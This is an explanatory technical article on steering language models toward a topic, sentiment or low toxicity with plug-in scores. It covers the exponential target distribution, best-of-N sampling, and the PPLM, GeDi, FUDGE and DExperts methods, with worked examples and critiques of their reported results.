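# Steering language models toward topic, sentiment and low toxicity with plug-in scores

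## What it means to steer a language model with a score

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes new text by sampling from them. Research on controllable text generation looks for ways to give that text a chosen property, such as a topic, a cheerful tone or an absence of insults. According to *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the text must have the chosen property and also stay fluent, helpful and varied.

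Plug-in steering leaves the pretrained model (the *base model*) unchanged and adds a separate component, the *attribute model*, which scores how strongly a text has the wanted property (the *attribute*). A word list, a classifier or a reward model can serve as the attribute model. The sampling procedure then shifts toward texts that score well. A developer could instead retrain the model for the attribute or write the request into the prompt. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) contrasts plug-in steering with earlier methods that had to fine-tune the entire model again for every new attribute.

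### Tokens, logits and perplexity

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far (the *prefix*, which includes the prompt), the model computes one raw number, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total turns the logits into probabilities. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, appending it to the prefix and starting over, until the draw produces a special end-of-text token. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the steps:

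$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Each step's probabilities add up to one, so the probabilities of all finished texts do too, as long as the model always stops eventually. Once a score enters the formula, the total is no longer guaranteed to be one.

The same product gives the usual proxy for fluency, the *perplexity* of a text, which is $\exp(-\frac{1}{T}\log p(x))$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model gave the text the same probability as if each token had been picked at random from 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, but it is unreliable, because a text that repeats one phrase over and over can have a very low perplexity.

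### The target distribution

The base model supplies $p(x)$, the probability of a text as such. The user wants $p(x \mid a)$, the probability of a text given that it has attribute $a$. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

A classifier estimates the factor $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that a given text $x$ has the attribute $a$, such as being positive or about politics. Combining a language model that was not trained for the attribute with a classifier that cannot generate text therefore defines a model that generates text with the attribute.

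Many useful scores are not probabilities, though. A reward model, which developers train to predict which of two texts a person will prefer, can output any real number. Exponentiating the score makes it positive, and the general form is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the *target distribution*, which a steering method tries to sample from. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Differences in score have a larger effect when the positive number $\beta$ is smaller, so $1/\beta$ is called the *control strength*. Setting $r(x) = \log p(a \mid x)$ and $\beta = 1$ recovers Bayes' rule.

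Papers in this area also speak of *energy*, a term from physics. An energy function gives every text a number $E(x)$, and the text's probability is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, so low energy means high probability. Taking logarithms of the target distribution shows that its energy is

$$E(x) = -\log p(x) - \frac{r(x)}{\beta}$$

A classifier's log-probability, a reward and a negative energy therefore occupy the same slot in the formula, and a method built for one of them accepts the others. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) works in this vocabulary: each soft constraint lowers a text's log-probability by the degree to which the text violates it. The form also makes it easy to combine attributes, because scores simply add. (Adding the log-probabilities for "positive" and "about sport" is only the correct Bayesian answer if the two attributes are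 independent given the text, a condition that is easy to forget.)

### Three continuations

Suppose the prompt is "The film was" and the base model has only three possible continuations. A sentiment classifier gives each a probability of being positive.

| Continuation | Base probability | Positive score | After multiplying by the score | After multiplying by the score cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
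| fine for a rainy evening | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| a waste of money | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| the best in years | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| *Average score* | 0.41 | | 0.59 | 0.74 |

The new probabilities in the fourth column are the products 0.300, 0.015 and 0.095, each divided by their sum, $Z = 0.41$. Most of the change comes from nearly removing the pan. The lukewarm continuation becomes more probable than before, even though its score is only 0.5, because the base model already gave it a fair probability and its strongest rival is almost gone.

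Cubing the score sets $\beta = 1/3$, which triples the control strength. This can be read as conditioning on three independent readers all finding the text positive, a stricter condition than the original. The rave review is now the most likely output, at more than five times its base probability. The average score rises from 0.41 to 0.74, but the output no longer looks much like what the base model would write.

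### Why the exponential form

"No longer looks much like" needs a measure, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution $q$ and the base model $p$ it is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if $p$ and $q$ agree everywhere, and it grows as $q$ puts more probability on texts that are improbable under $p$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the example, multiplying by the score gives a divergence of 0.26 nats, and multiplying by its cube gives 0.77. Always printing the rave would give $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$ nats, with an average score of 0.95. Researchers care about the divergence because a small value suggests that the base model's capabilities largely survive (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*).

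So here is a cleaner way to state the user's wish. Among all distributions whose average score reaches a required level $\mu$, find the one closest to the base model in KL divergence. If the base model already reaches $\mu$, nothing has to change. Otherwise the standard method is Lagrange multipliers: attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the requirement on the average score and another, $\nu$, to the requirement that probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to each $q(x)$ to zero:

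$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + 1 - \lambda\,r(x) - \nu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$$

This is the target distribution again, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. The control strength is thus the multiplier on the user's requirement. It is the rate, in nats per unit of score, at which the KL divergence from the base model grows as the average score increases.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, stated the result for any number of scores at once and gave a method for finding the multipliers. They drew a large batch of texts from the base model, weighted each by $e^{\lambda r(x)}$, computed the weighted average score, and adjusted $\lambda$ until that average matched the requirement.

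A different starting point leads to the same place. Developers who fine-tune models with reinforcement learning usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible solution is the target distribution above. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats in a few lines, rests on one identity:

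$$\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] - \beta\,D(q \,\|\, p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D(q \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$, and the second is best when $q = p^*$. Without the penalty, the optimal model always outputs the single highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a perfect reward would cause this collapse, because maximising the average score does not reward variety.

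The exponential form minimises divergence for a given average of whatever is in the exponent. Cubing the classifier's probability $s(x)$ puts its logarithm there, so it minimises divergence for a given average log-score. The optimal way to reach an average score of 0.74 in the example is to multiply by $e^{4.64\,s(x)}$ instead. This gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.03 and 0.56, with a divergence of 0.75 nats compared with 0.77 for cubing. The difference is small here, but cubing almost eliminates texts with scores near zero, whereas using the plain score in the exponent only makes them rare.

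### Degrees, thresholds and hard limits

An attribute such as positive sentiment comes in degrees. A requirement on it, which the user states through a score, is a *preference constraint*. A soft constraint only makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An average constraint fixes the mean score over many outputs but doesn't guarantee the score of any one of them. In the table's last column, the mean is 0.74, yet nearly half of the outputs are the lukewarm sentence. Khalifa and colleagues also used averages for requirements that no single text could satisfy, such as having half of all generated texts mention a female character.

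A threshold turns the graded score into a test that a text passes or fails. Let $b(x)$ be 1 for a text that passes and 0 otherwise. The target is then $p(x)\,b(x)/Z$. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) characterises this as the closest distribution to the base model among those that never fail the test. The target's divergence from the base model equals minus the logarithm of the base model's pass rate. In the example, a threshold of 0.4 removes only the pan and gives a divergence of 0.36 nats, while a threshold of 0.9 leaves only the rave and gives the full 2.30.

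*Hard constraints* use the same formula for yes-or-no requirements, such as containing a given word. A few lines of code can check whether a text contains the word "budget", whereas a sentiment score above 0.9 shows only how the classifier rated the text.

### Why drawing from the target is hard

We can use the formula to compute how much more probable one finished text is than another under the target, since $Z$ cancels, and Markov chain sampling uses this ratio. But generating a text from scratch requires a separate procedure. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend separating the choice of target from the sampling procedure, because either can fail on its own. The score may not capture what the user wants, or the procedure may sample from a distribution other than the target.

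$Z$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of length 20. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) illustrates the problem with a simple requirement, that the text end in the word "love". Its probability is a sum over all sequences with that ending. A score from a neural network adds a further difficulty because it does not split into separate contributions from the tokens.

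The score applies to the finished text, but the base model writes from left to right. After "The film was not", the next words could be "as bad as the reviews claimed" or "worth the ticket", so the sentiment is still open. An exact rule for choosing the next token exists, but it requires averaging $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ over all the ways the base model might continue after each candidate token.

Correcting each step locally, without considering later tokens, distorts the probabilities even when it enforces the rule. One such method bans the tokens that break the rule and rescales the rest. Suppose a text starts with A or B with equal probability, and a forbidden word follows A nine times in ten and B one time in ten. Nine in ten of the base model's acceptable texts therefore start with B. Local banning still starts half of all texts with A, because there is nothing to ban at the first token.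 *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) describes the effect as favouring texts that are locally likely over those that are globally likely.

Almost certainly, no algorithm can compute the sums efficiently in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that the problem is hard even when the only requirement is a fixed length. The proof uses a model that writes $m$ random bits, one for each true-or-false variable in a logical formula. If the bits satisfy the formula, the text ends at once; otherwise, the model adds one more token first. The probability that a text has exactly $m+1$ tokens, including the end token, is therefore the number of solutions of the formula divided by $2^m$. An algorithm that could compute this probability efficiently for every such model could also count the solutions of any logical formula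 efficiently, a problem that computer scientists regard as even harder than finding one solution. Conditioning on a given beginning remains easy, because the model can start from it. The theorem concerns exact answers in the worst case, so approximations may still do well on ordinary text.

### Drawing many and keeping the best

The simplest remedy is to score only complete texts, so that there is no need to predict how a partial text will continue. For a hard constraint or a threshold, the system draws complete texts from the base model until one passes. Kim and colleagues note that this gives exactly the right distribution. For a graded score, the common procedure is *best-of-N sampling*, which draws $N$ complete texts, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no access to the model's internals and no training beyond that of the scorer.

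Best-of-N also comes close to the exponential target. Beirami and colleagues show that, when no two texts tie, the chance of returning a given text is exactly $F^N - F_-^N$, where $F$ is the probability that a base-model draw scores no higher than that text and $F_-$ is the probability that it scores lower. For the three continuations and $N = 7$, this gives 0.48, 0.00 and 0.52, almost the same as cubing the score. The divergence from the base model is 0.75 nats. Many papers had computed it as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which would be 1.09 here, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound. The bound is usually close for real language models because any single long text is so improbable that the same one rarely turns up twice, as *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) explains. In that setting, the highest-scoring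 of $N$ draws also outscores a fresh draw from the base model with probability $N/(N+1)$.

A small change to best-of-n sampling makes its output approach the target distribution as $N$ grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing $N$ texts and picking one at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$. The KL divergence from the target shrinks at a rate of $1/N$, but the constant depends heavily on control strength. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the divergence by $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))/N$. Ten draws bring this bound under 0.03 nats at $\beta = 1$, but guaranteeing even 0.1 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ takes about 55,000 draws.

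Every method that only selects among the base model's samples works poorly when the desired attribute is rare, because selection doesn't make the model produce it more often. If one text in 10,000 has the attribute, a hundred draws have about a 1% chance of including such a text, and it takes roughly 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding one.

When the score is imperfect, a larger $N$ makes it more likely that the search finds texts the scorer overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a reward model as the scorer. As $N$ grew, the reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose and then fell. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern for three base models and concludes that a developer cannot tell from the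 score alone when to stop increasing $N$. The same problem would be easier to miss with sentiment, because there is no answer key to check the texts against.

Scorer error can do more harm when the desired attribute is rare. Huang and colleagues measure how well the base model covers a desired distribution by $C$, the average ratio of desired to base probability. If one in 10,000 of the base model's texts has the attribute, restricting the model to those texts gives a $C$ of 10,000. They prove that in the worst case any procedure falls short of the desired average quality by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}$ times the scorer's typical error. In this example, a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 can produce a shortfall of 0.25.

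Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, think the earlier analysis judged best-of-N too harshly by measuring average reward. Huang and colleagues had shown that best-of-N misses the best achievable average reward under realistic coverage. But best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal when judged by how often its output wins a pairwise comparison, which is closer to how developers train and test reward models. This correction seems fair, but it does not help with rare attributes. Sriraman and Block agree that $N$ has to be very large where the base model gives little probability to good texts, and that an oversized $N$ makes exploitation of the scorer more likely.

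The problem gets worse with length. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* studies a deliberately simple model in which tokens are independent and a text's score is the average of its tokens' scores. Long texts then all score close to the mean, and the chance that one draw beats the mean by $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$ for a text of $m$ tokens. Beating the mean by 0.2 takes at least about 3,000 draws on average at 100 tokens, and nearly nine million at 200. Choosing the best of several candidates *at every token* removes the dependence on length, and a few candidates per step can be enough. Tokens in real text are far from independent, as the paper notes, but the comparison explains why so much work went into steering during generation instead of after it. Steering during generation requires a score for every unfinished prefix, which a classifier trained on finished texts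 does not reliably provide.

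## Steering hidden states with gradients: the Plug and Play Language Model, 2019

The earliest plug-in methods avoided the problem of scoring unfinished text by scoring single words. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, described a poetry generator that lets users adjust the style with sliders. For each candidate next word $w$, the program adds a weighted sum of word features to the log-probability:

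$$\text{score}(w) = \log p(w \mid x_{<t}) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(w)$$

One feature $f_i(w)$ is 1 if the word is on a list of topical words and 0 otherwise. Another is the word's sentiment score from a dictionary. Adding $\lambda_i f_i(w)$ to a log-probability multiplies the probability by $e^{\lambda_i f_i(w)}$, so this *weighted decoding* applies the same exponential form to one word at a time. A word the user explicitly requests gets a weight of 5, which makes it about 150 times as probable relative to the other candidates.

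In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) used weighted decoding to make a chatbot sound less generic by choosing rarer words. In reply to "Yes, I'm studying law at the moment", a weight of 3 added a sensible follow-up question to the default answer. A weight of 7 produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and a weight of 10 produced gibberish. A penalty on question words, meant to reduce questions, can also suppress a statement such as "I'm learning how to knit".

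In *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018) replaced the word features with four neural networks, which rate the text for repetition, contradiction, relevance and word choice. They trained three of the four on prefixes, so that the training data resembled the unfinished texts the networks would later rate. For continuations of novels, human judges preferred the result to the base model's text by 47% to 32%. But the scores measured general quality, not an attribute that a user could choose.

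Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) instead built the control into the model's weights. They trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 GB of text in which every sequence began with a *control code* for its source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. For product reviews the code can include the rating, so "Reviews Rating: 5.0" requests a positive review. CTRL learns $p(x \mid a)$ directly, so it needs no attribute model. Training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores, and users can only request what the codes cover.

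In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released earlier that year, to write more positive continuations. The training combines a reward model with a KL penalty, so in principle it aims at the same target distribution as plug-in steering, but it changes the model's weights. According to OpenAI, labellers chose the best of four texts, and 5,000 such choices were enough to change the model's style.

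### One step of PPLM

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), from researchers at Uber AI, Caltech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, changes the model's memory of the text so far without changing its weights. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that stores two vectors per layer for every token it has processed, a *key* and a *value*. To predict the next token, the network compares the current position with all the stored keys, and how well each key matches determines how much of its value enters the computation. Earlier text can influence the next token only through this cache, which *Plug and Play Language Models* calls $H_t$.

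To produce one token, PPLM goes through these steps:

1. A forward pass through GPT-2 gives the next-token probabilities, from which the attribute model computes its score, $\log p(a \mid x)$.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient of that score, meaning the direction in which a small change to the keys and values raises it fastest.
3. The program shifts the cache a little in that direction, and repeats the first two steps with the shifted cache, for 3 to 10 updates in all.
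4. A last forward pass with the shifted cache gives new next-token probabilities $\tilde{p}$.
5. The program blends $\tilde{p}$ with the unmodified probabilities $p$ and draws the token from the ten most probable candidates.

The shift $\Delta H_t$ starts at zero, and each update is

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)}{\|\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)\|^{\gamma}}$$

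The step size $\alpha$ sets the strength of control. Dividing by a power of the gradient's length keeps a very steep score from causing a huge jump. With $\gamma = 1$, the setting for sentiment, every step has length $\alpha$ in each layer. For topics, one topical word somewhere in the passage is enough, so the researchers instead divided by the largest gradient seen so far in the text. This makes the updates smaller at positions where a topical word would fit badly.

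Left unchecked, these updates soon push the text into regions where the classifier gives high scores to nonsense. PPLM has two safeguards against this. The gradient includes a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, on the KL divergence between the shifted and the unshifted next-token probabilities. The blending in the last step then takes a weighted geometric mean:

$$p_{\text{final}}(w) \propto \tilde{p}(w)^{\,g}\; p(w)^{\,1-g}, \qquad g \text{ between } 0.8 \text{ and } 0.95$$

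Suppose the updates raise a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1. With $g = 0.9$, the blend lowers it to 0.05 before rescaling, so even a small weight on the base model halves the probability of a token that was very unlikely under that model.

Langevin sampling, which follows a gradient but also adds random noise, inspired PPLM's update. The exact form of Langevin sampling also accepts or rejects each move so that the samples follow a chosen distribution. PPLM's update moves toward a higher score without noise or an acceptance test, so the finished texts are not guaranteed to follow the target distribution $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$.

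PPLM then applies best-of-N sampling. It generates ten drafts, discards the overly repetitive ones, and ranks the rest by the attribute model's score.

### A word list and a one-layer classifier

For topics, the attribute model is a list of words $w_1, \dots, w_k$, such as "atom", "gravity" and "laboratory" for science. Its score is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is on the list:

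$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{t+1}(w_i)$$

Weighted decoding could use the same list, but it would leave the relative probabilities of unlisted words unchanged. PPLM raises the probability of listed words by changing the cache, which affects every token's probability, so related words tend to become more likely too. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". However, listed words with more than one meaning can still appear in the wrong sense. Given "The pizza" and the topic of space, PPLM described a restaurant's seating, "including space for an outdoor space space".

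For sentiment, the attribute model is a single-layer classifier with about 1,000 parameters for each attribute. Its input is the average of GPT-2's internal vectors over the text. The researchers trained it on SST-5, a set of sentences from film reviews with five grades of sentiment. The classifier rates the text together with its next token, but a gradient cannot pass through the random draw that selects that token. PPLM therefore feeds GPT-2 a blend of all possible next tokens, each weighted by its probability. The resulting estimate is biased and looks only one token ahead.

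### What the gradients and the ranking each contributed

The researchers steered the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They compared four variants: plain GPT-2, ranking without gradients, gradients without ranking, and both together. For topics, each variant produced 420 texts, three for each combination of seven topics and 20 prefixes such as "In summary". For sentiment, each produced 90 texts from 15 prefixes such as "The lake". Nine annotators saw the texts in pairs without knowing which variant had produced which. Three annotators judged each pair, choosing either the text that better matched the requested attribute, "both" or "neither", and the majority answer counted. The annotators also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

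| Variant | Topic, human (%) | Sentiment, human (%) | Sentiment, classifier (%) | Fluency, topic | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 52.2 | 3.60 | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8 | 41.5 | 62.2 | 3.68 | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9 | 39.6 | 64.4 | 3.39 | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7 | 73.7 | 78.8 | 3.52 | 3.29 |

For topics, the gradients produced nearly all of the improvement. Ranking had few on-topic drafts to select from, because plain GPT-2 wrote about religion or military matters in only about one text in 20. The selection was also weaker for topics, because the researchers kept the best three of ten drafts, compared with only the best one for sentiment. The paper's reported average of 46.9% for gradients alone doesn't match its breakdown by topic, which lists 4.7% for space and 5.8% for computers and gives an average of about 34%. Both figures rise to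 45% or more when ranking is added, so each is probably missing a digit.

The results for positive sentiment show how gradients and ranking work together. Only 3.7% of plain GPT-2's texts counted as positive. At that rate, ten independent drafts include at least one positive text 31% of the time, so ranking alone, at 28.1%, did about as well as it could. Gradients alone reached 41.5%. Ten drafts at that rate would almost always include a positive one, but gradients and ranking together reached only 74.8%. The main limit was now the one-layer classifier's accuracy in ranking the drafts, rather than a shortage of positive ones.

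### Human and classifier verdicts

The sentiment results also include scores from an external classifier that was not used for steering. The researchers trained it on IMDB film reviews, and it labels every text as either positive or negative. Plain GPT-2 scored 52.2% with this classifier and 19.3% with the annotators.

Both numbers describe a model that is not steered toward the requested sentiment. If the classifier labels a share $s$ of that model's texts positive, its label matches a request for positive text $s$ of the time and a request for negative text $1-s$ of the time, which averages 50% whatever the texts are like. The annotators could also answer "neither", and most unsteered continuations of "The lake" express no strong feeling. They found the requested sentiment in 34.8% of the texts when it was negative and in 3.7% when it was positive, an average of 19.3%. The classifier's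 scale therefore effectively starts at 50%, so PPLM's gain of 27 points on it is not obviously smaller than its gain of 54 points with the annotators.

Chance does not fully explain the gap between the annotators' scores and the classifier's. CTRL scored 76.7% with the annotators and 96.6% with the classifier. If the classifier had agreed with the annotators on every success and guessed on the rest, CTRL would have scored 88%. The same rule predicts 87% for PPLM, which scored 78.8%. A likely reason for the difference is that CTRL's control code prompted it to write product reviews, and the classifier was trained on film reviews.

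The classifier and the annotators disagreed most about the GPT-2 model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. For positive sentiment, the classifier scored it at 77.8%, almost level with PPLM, while the annotators scored it at 13.3%, compared with 84.4% for PPLM. The paper's detailed table gives 26.7% instead of 13.3%, which would still leave a very large gap.

### PPLM against the alternatives

| Human judgement | PPLM (%) | Other method (%) |
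|---|---|---|
| Topic, against CTRL | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| Topic, against weighted decoding | 47.8 | 35.7 |
| Sentiment, against CTRL | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| Positive sentiment, against fine-tuned GPT-2 | 84.4 | 13.3 |
| Sentiment, against weighted decoding | 61.1 | 18.9 |

PPLM's sentiment score ranges from 61.1% to 84.4% depending on the system it is compared with. Part of this variation arises because the comparison with the fine-tuned model covered only positive sentiment. But the judgement of a text also depends on the text it is paired with, so these percentages do not measure PPLM's absolute success rate.

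The comparison with CTRL uses very few texts. CTRL nearly always picks the most probable token, so the researchers took one text per prefix, which left 30 texts for sentiment. The difference between 70.0% and 76.7% is two texts. For topics, CTRL had no codes for military matters or space, and the other five topics gave 100 texts per method. PPLM's six-point lead on those topics could easily be chance. The experiment still supports the finding that a frozen model with a word list or a tiny classifier came close to a model almost five times its size that had learned the control in training.

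The claim that shifting hidden states works better than reweighting the output is harder to accept, because it rests on a comparison with weighted decoding, which *Plug and Play Language Models* itself calls a weak baseline. For sentiment, the researchers multiplied each candidate token's probability by the classifier's probability for the text with that token added, which applies Bayes' rule at each step. This scored 18.9%, no better than plain GPT-2. But the classifier averages over the whole text, so one more token hardly changes its output, and the researchers did not compensate by raising the control strength, the exponent on the classifier's probability. PPLM had ten updates per token and the best of ten drafts. A better classifier or a higher exponent might have closed much of the gap.

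### The toxicity test

To reduce toxicity, the researchers trained a one-layer classifier on data from a public competition for detecting toxic comments, and moved the cache against the classifier's gradient. They did not rank the outputs in this experiment. Four volunteers labelled the outputs as toxic or not.

Steering reduced the number of toxic continuations from 318 to 23 out of 500 (63.6% to 4.6%) on ten adversarial prompts, which are strings of words that an earlier team's search program had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. The researchers also tried three ordinary one-word prompts, with 50 texts each before and after steering. The toxic share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks", a difference of one text. None of these changes is statistically significant (p = 0.23, 0.07 and 0.36).

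The evidence is too thin to tell whether the method works well on ordinary prompts, although the paper concludes that it does so on both kinds. The large drop in toxicity on adversarial prompts may not be entirely due to the toxicity classifier. The search program had tuned those prompts to an unmodified GPT-2, so almost any disturbance of the hidden states might stop them from working. Shifting the cache in random directions would have shown how much of the drop the classifier caused.

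### Fluency and cost

Steering too strongly makes PPLM's output repetitive. With the prefix "The potato" and the topic of science, a step size of 0.01 gave a plausible passage about research on potatoes, but at 0.05 the text repeated the word "experiment" over and over. In one example with a step size of 0.03, stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens prevented this kind of repetition.

Fluency suffered at normal settings too. For sentiment, gradients alone lowered the human fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79, and ranking brought it back to 3.29. Perplexity, which the researchers measured with a separate model, did not reflect this drop, at 42.1 for plain GPT-2 and 41.8 with gradients. It was also misleadingly high, at 217, for the fine-tuned GPT-2, whose texts the annotators rated 3.31, about as fluent as PPLM's with ranking.

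PPLM takes much more computation than plain GPT-2, which needs one forward pass per token. Each PPLM update adds a forward and a backward pass. The sentiment experiments used ten updates per token and ten drafts for each text kept, or 100 gradient updates per token of final text. The topic experiments used three updates per token, with three of every ten drafts kept, or about ten updates per token of final text.

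## Reweighting the next token: GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, 2020 to 2021

GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, which all appeared within a year and a half of PPLM, leave the base model's internal state alone and change only the next-token probabilities. They are therefore forms of weighted decoding, the approach PPLM had easily beaten. Unlike earlier versions, they multiply the probabilities by an estimate of how the finished text will turn out.

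### The exact rule

Let $p(a \mid x_{\le t})$ be the chance that the finished text has attribute $a$ if the base model writes the rest unaided. It is an average over every possible continuation $y$:

$$p(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_y p(y \mid x_{\le t})\,p(a \mid x_{\le t}, y)$$

Applying Bayes' rule to a single token gives

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\frac{p(a \mid x_{\le t})}{p(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

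The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so a sampler only has to multiply each candidate's base probability by the chance that the finished text will have the attribute, then rescale the results to add up to one.

Following this rule at every step samples exactly from the target distribution, because each step's numerator cancels the next step's denominator and the product over the whole text is $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)/p(a)$. For a general score $r(x)$, the average of $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ over continuations replaces the probability of the attribute, and later methods use rewards to train models that estimate this average.

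The factors change the base model's probabilities only if they differ between candidates. After "The director shot the film in", the next word hardly affects whether the review ends up positive, so all candidates get nearly the same factor and their probabilities barely change.

### Three estimates of the second factor

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, estimate the factor directly with a classifier $B$ trained on prefixes. They cut each training text at many points and give every piece the label of the whole. From such pairs the classifier learns how often texts that begin in a given way go on to have the attribute. FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) then computes

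$$p_{\text{FUDGE}}(v) \propto p(v \mid x_{<t})\;B(x_{<t}, v)$$

for the 200 candidates $v$ with the highest base probability, and ignores the rest to save time. Yang and Klein add no exponent for control strength. They mention that it would be trivial to do so, but that it would depart from Bayes' rule.

An ordinary classifier has to read every candidate separately, which is why FUDGE stops at 200. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 into a *class-conditional* language model, which, like CTRL, writes text of the kind that a control code requests. One pass with the code for the attribute and one with the code for its opposite give two probabilities for every token. Bayes' rule turns them into a class probability:

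$$P(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P_a(x_{\le t})^{\kappa/t}}{P_a(x_{\le t})^{\kappa/t} + P_{\bar a}(x_{\le t})^{\kappa/t}}$$

Here $P_a$ and $P_{\bar a}$ are the probabilities of the text so far under the two codes, and $\kappa$ is a scale that the model learns in training. Dividing by the length $t$ keeps the result from moving toward 0 or 1 just because the text gets longer. GeDi then multiplies each base probability by $P(a \mid x_{\le t})^{\omega}$, where the control strength $\omega$ is 30. A filter removes most tokens with a low class probability. It keeps every token whose class probability is above 0.8, plus just enough of the highest-ranked tokens to hold a fifth of the reweighted probability.

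The method is cheap. Steering the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the plain model and 3.116 for PPLM.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, also use two language models, an *expert* fine-tuned on text with the attribute and an *anti-expert* fine-tuned on text with its opposite. They skip the conversion to a class probability and add the difference between the two models' logits to the base model's:

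$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p'(v) \propto p(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Before this step, DExperts keeps only the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the base model's probability. A discarded token cannot be chosen, however high the experts score it.

### One step with three candidates

Suppose the prefix is "The film was" and the base model has three candidates for the next token. To compare only the formulas, assume that FUDGE's classifier gives the true probabilities and that the two class-conditional models match the base model's token probabilities in the positive and negative texts it generates.

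| | superb | not | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a positive finished text | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Probability in positive texts | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Probability in negative texts | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| **Exact rule** | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| FUDGE | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| GeDi, $\omega = 1$ | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| DExperts, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
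| GeDi, $\omega = 30$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DExperts, $\alpha = 3.2$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

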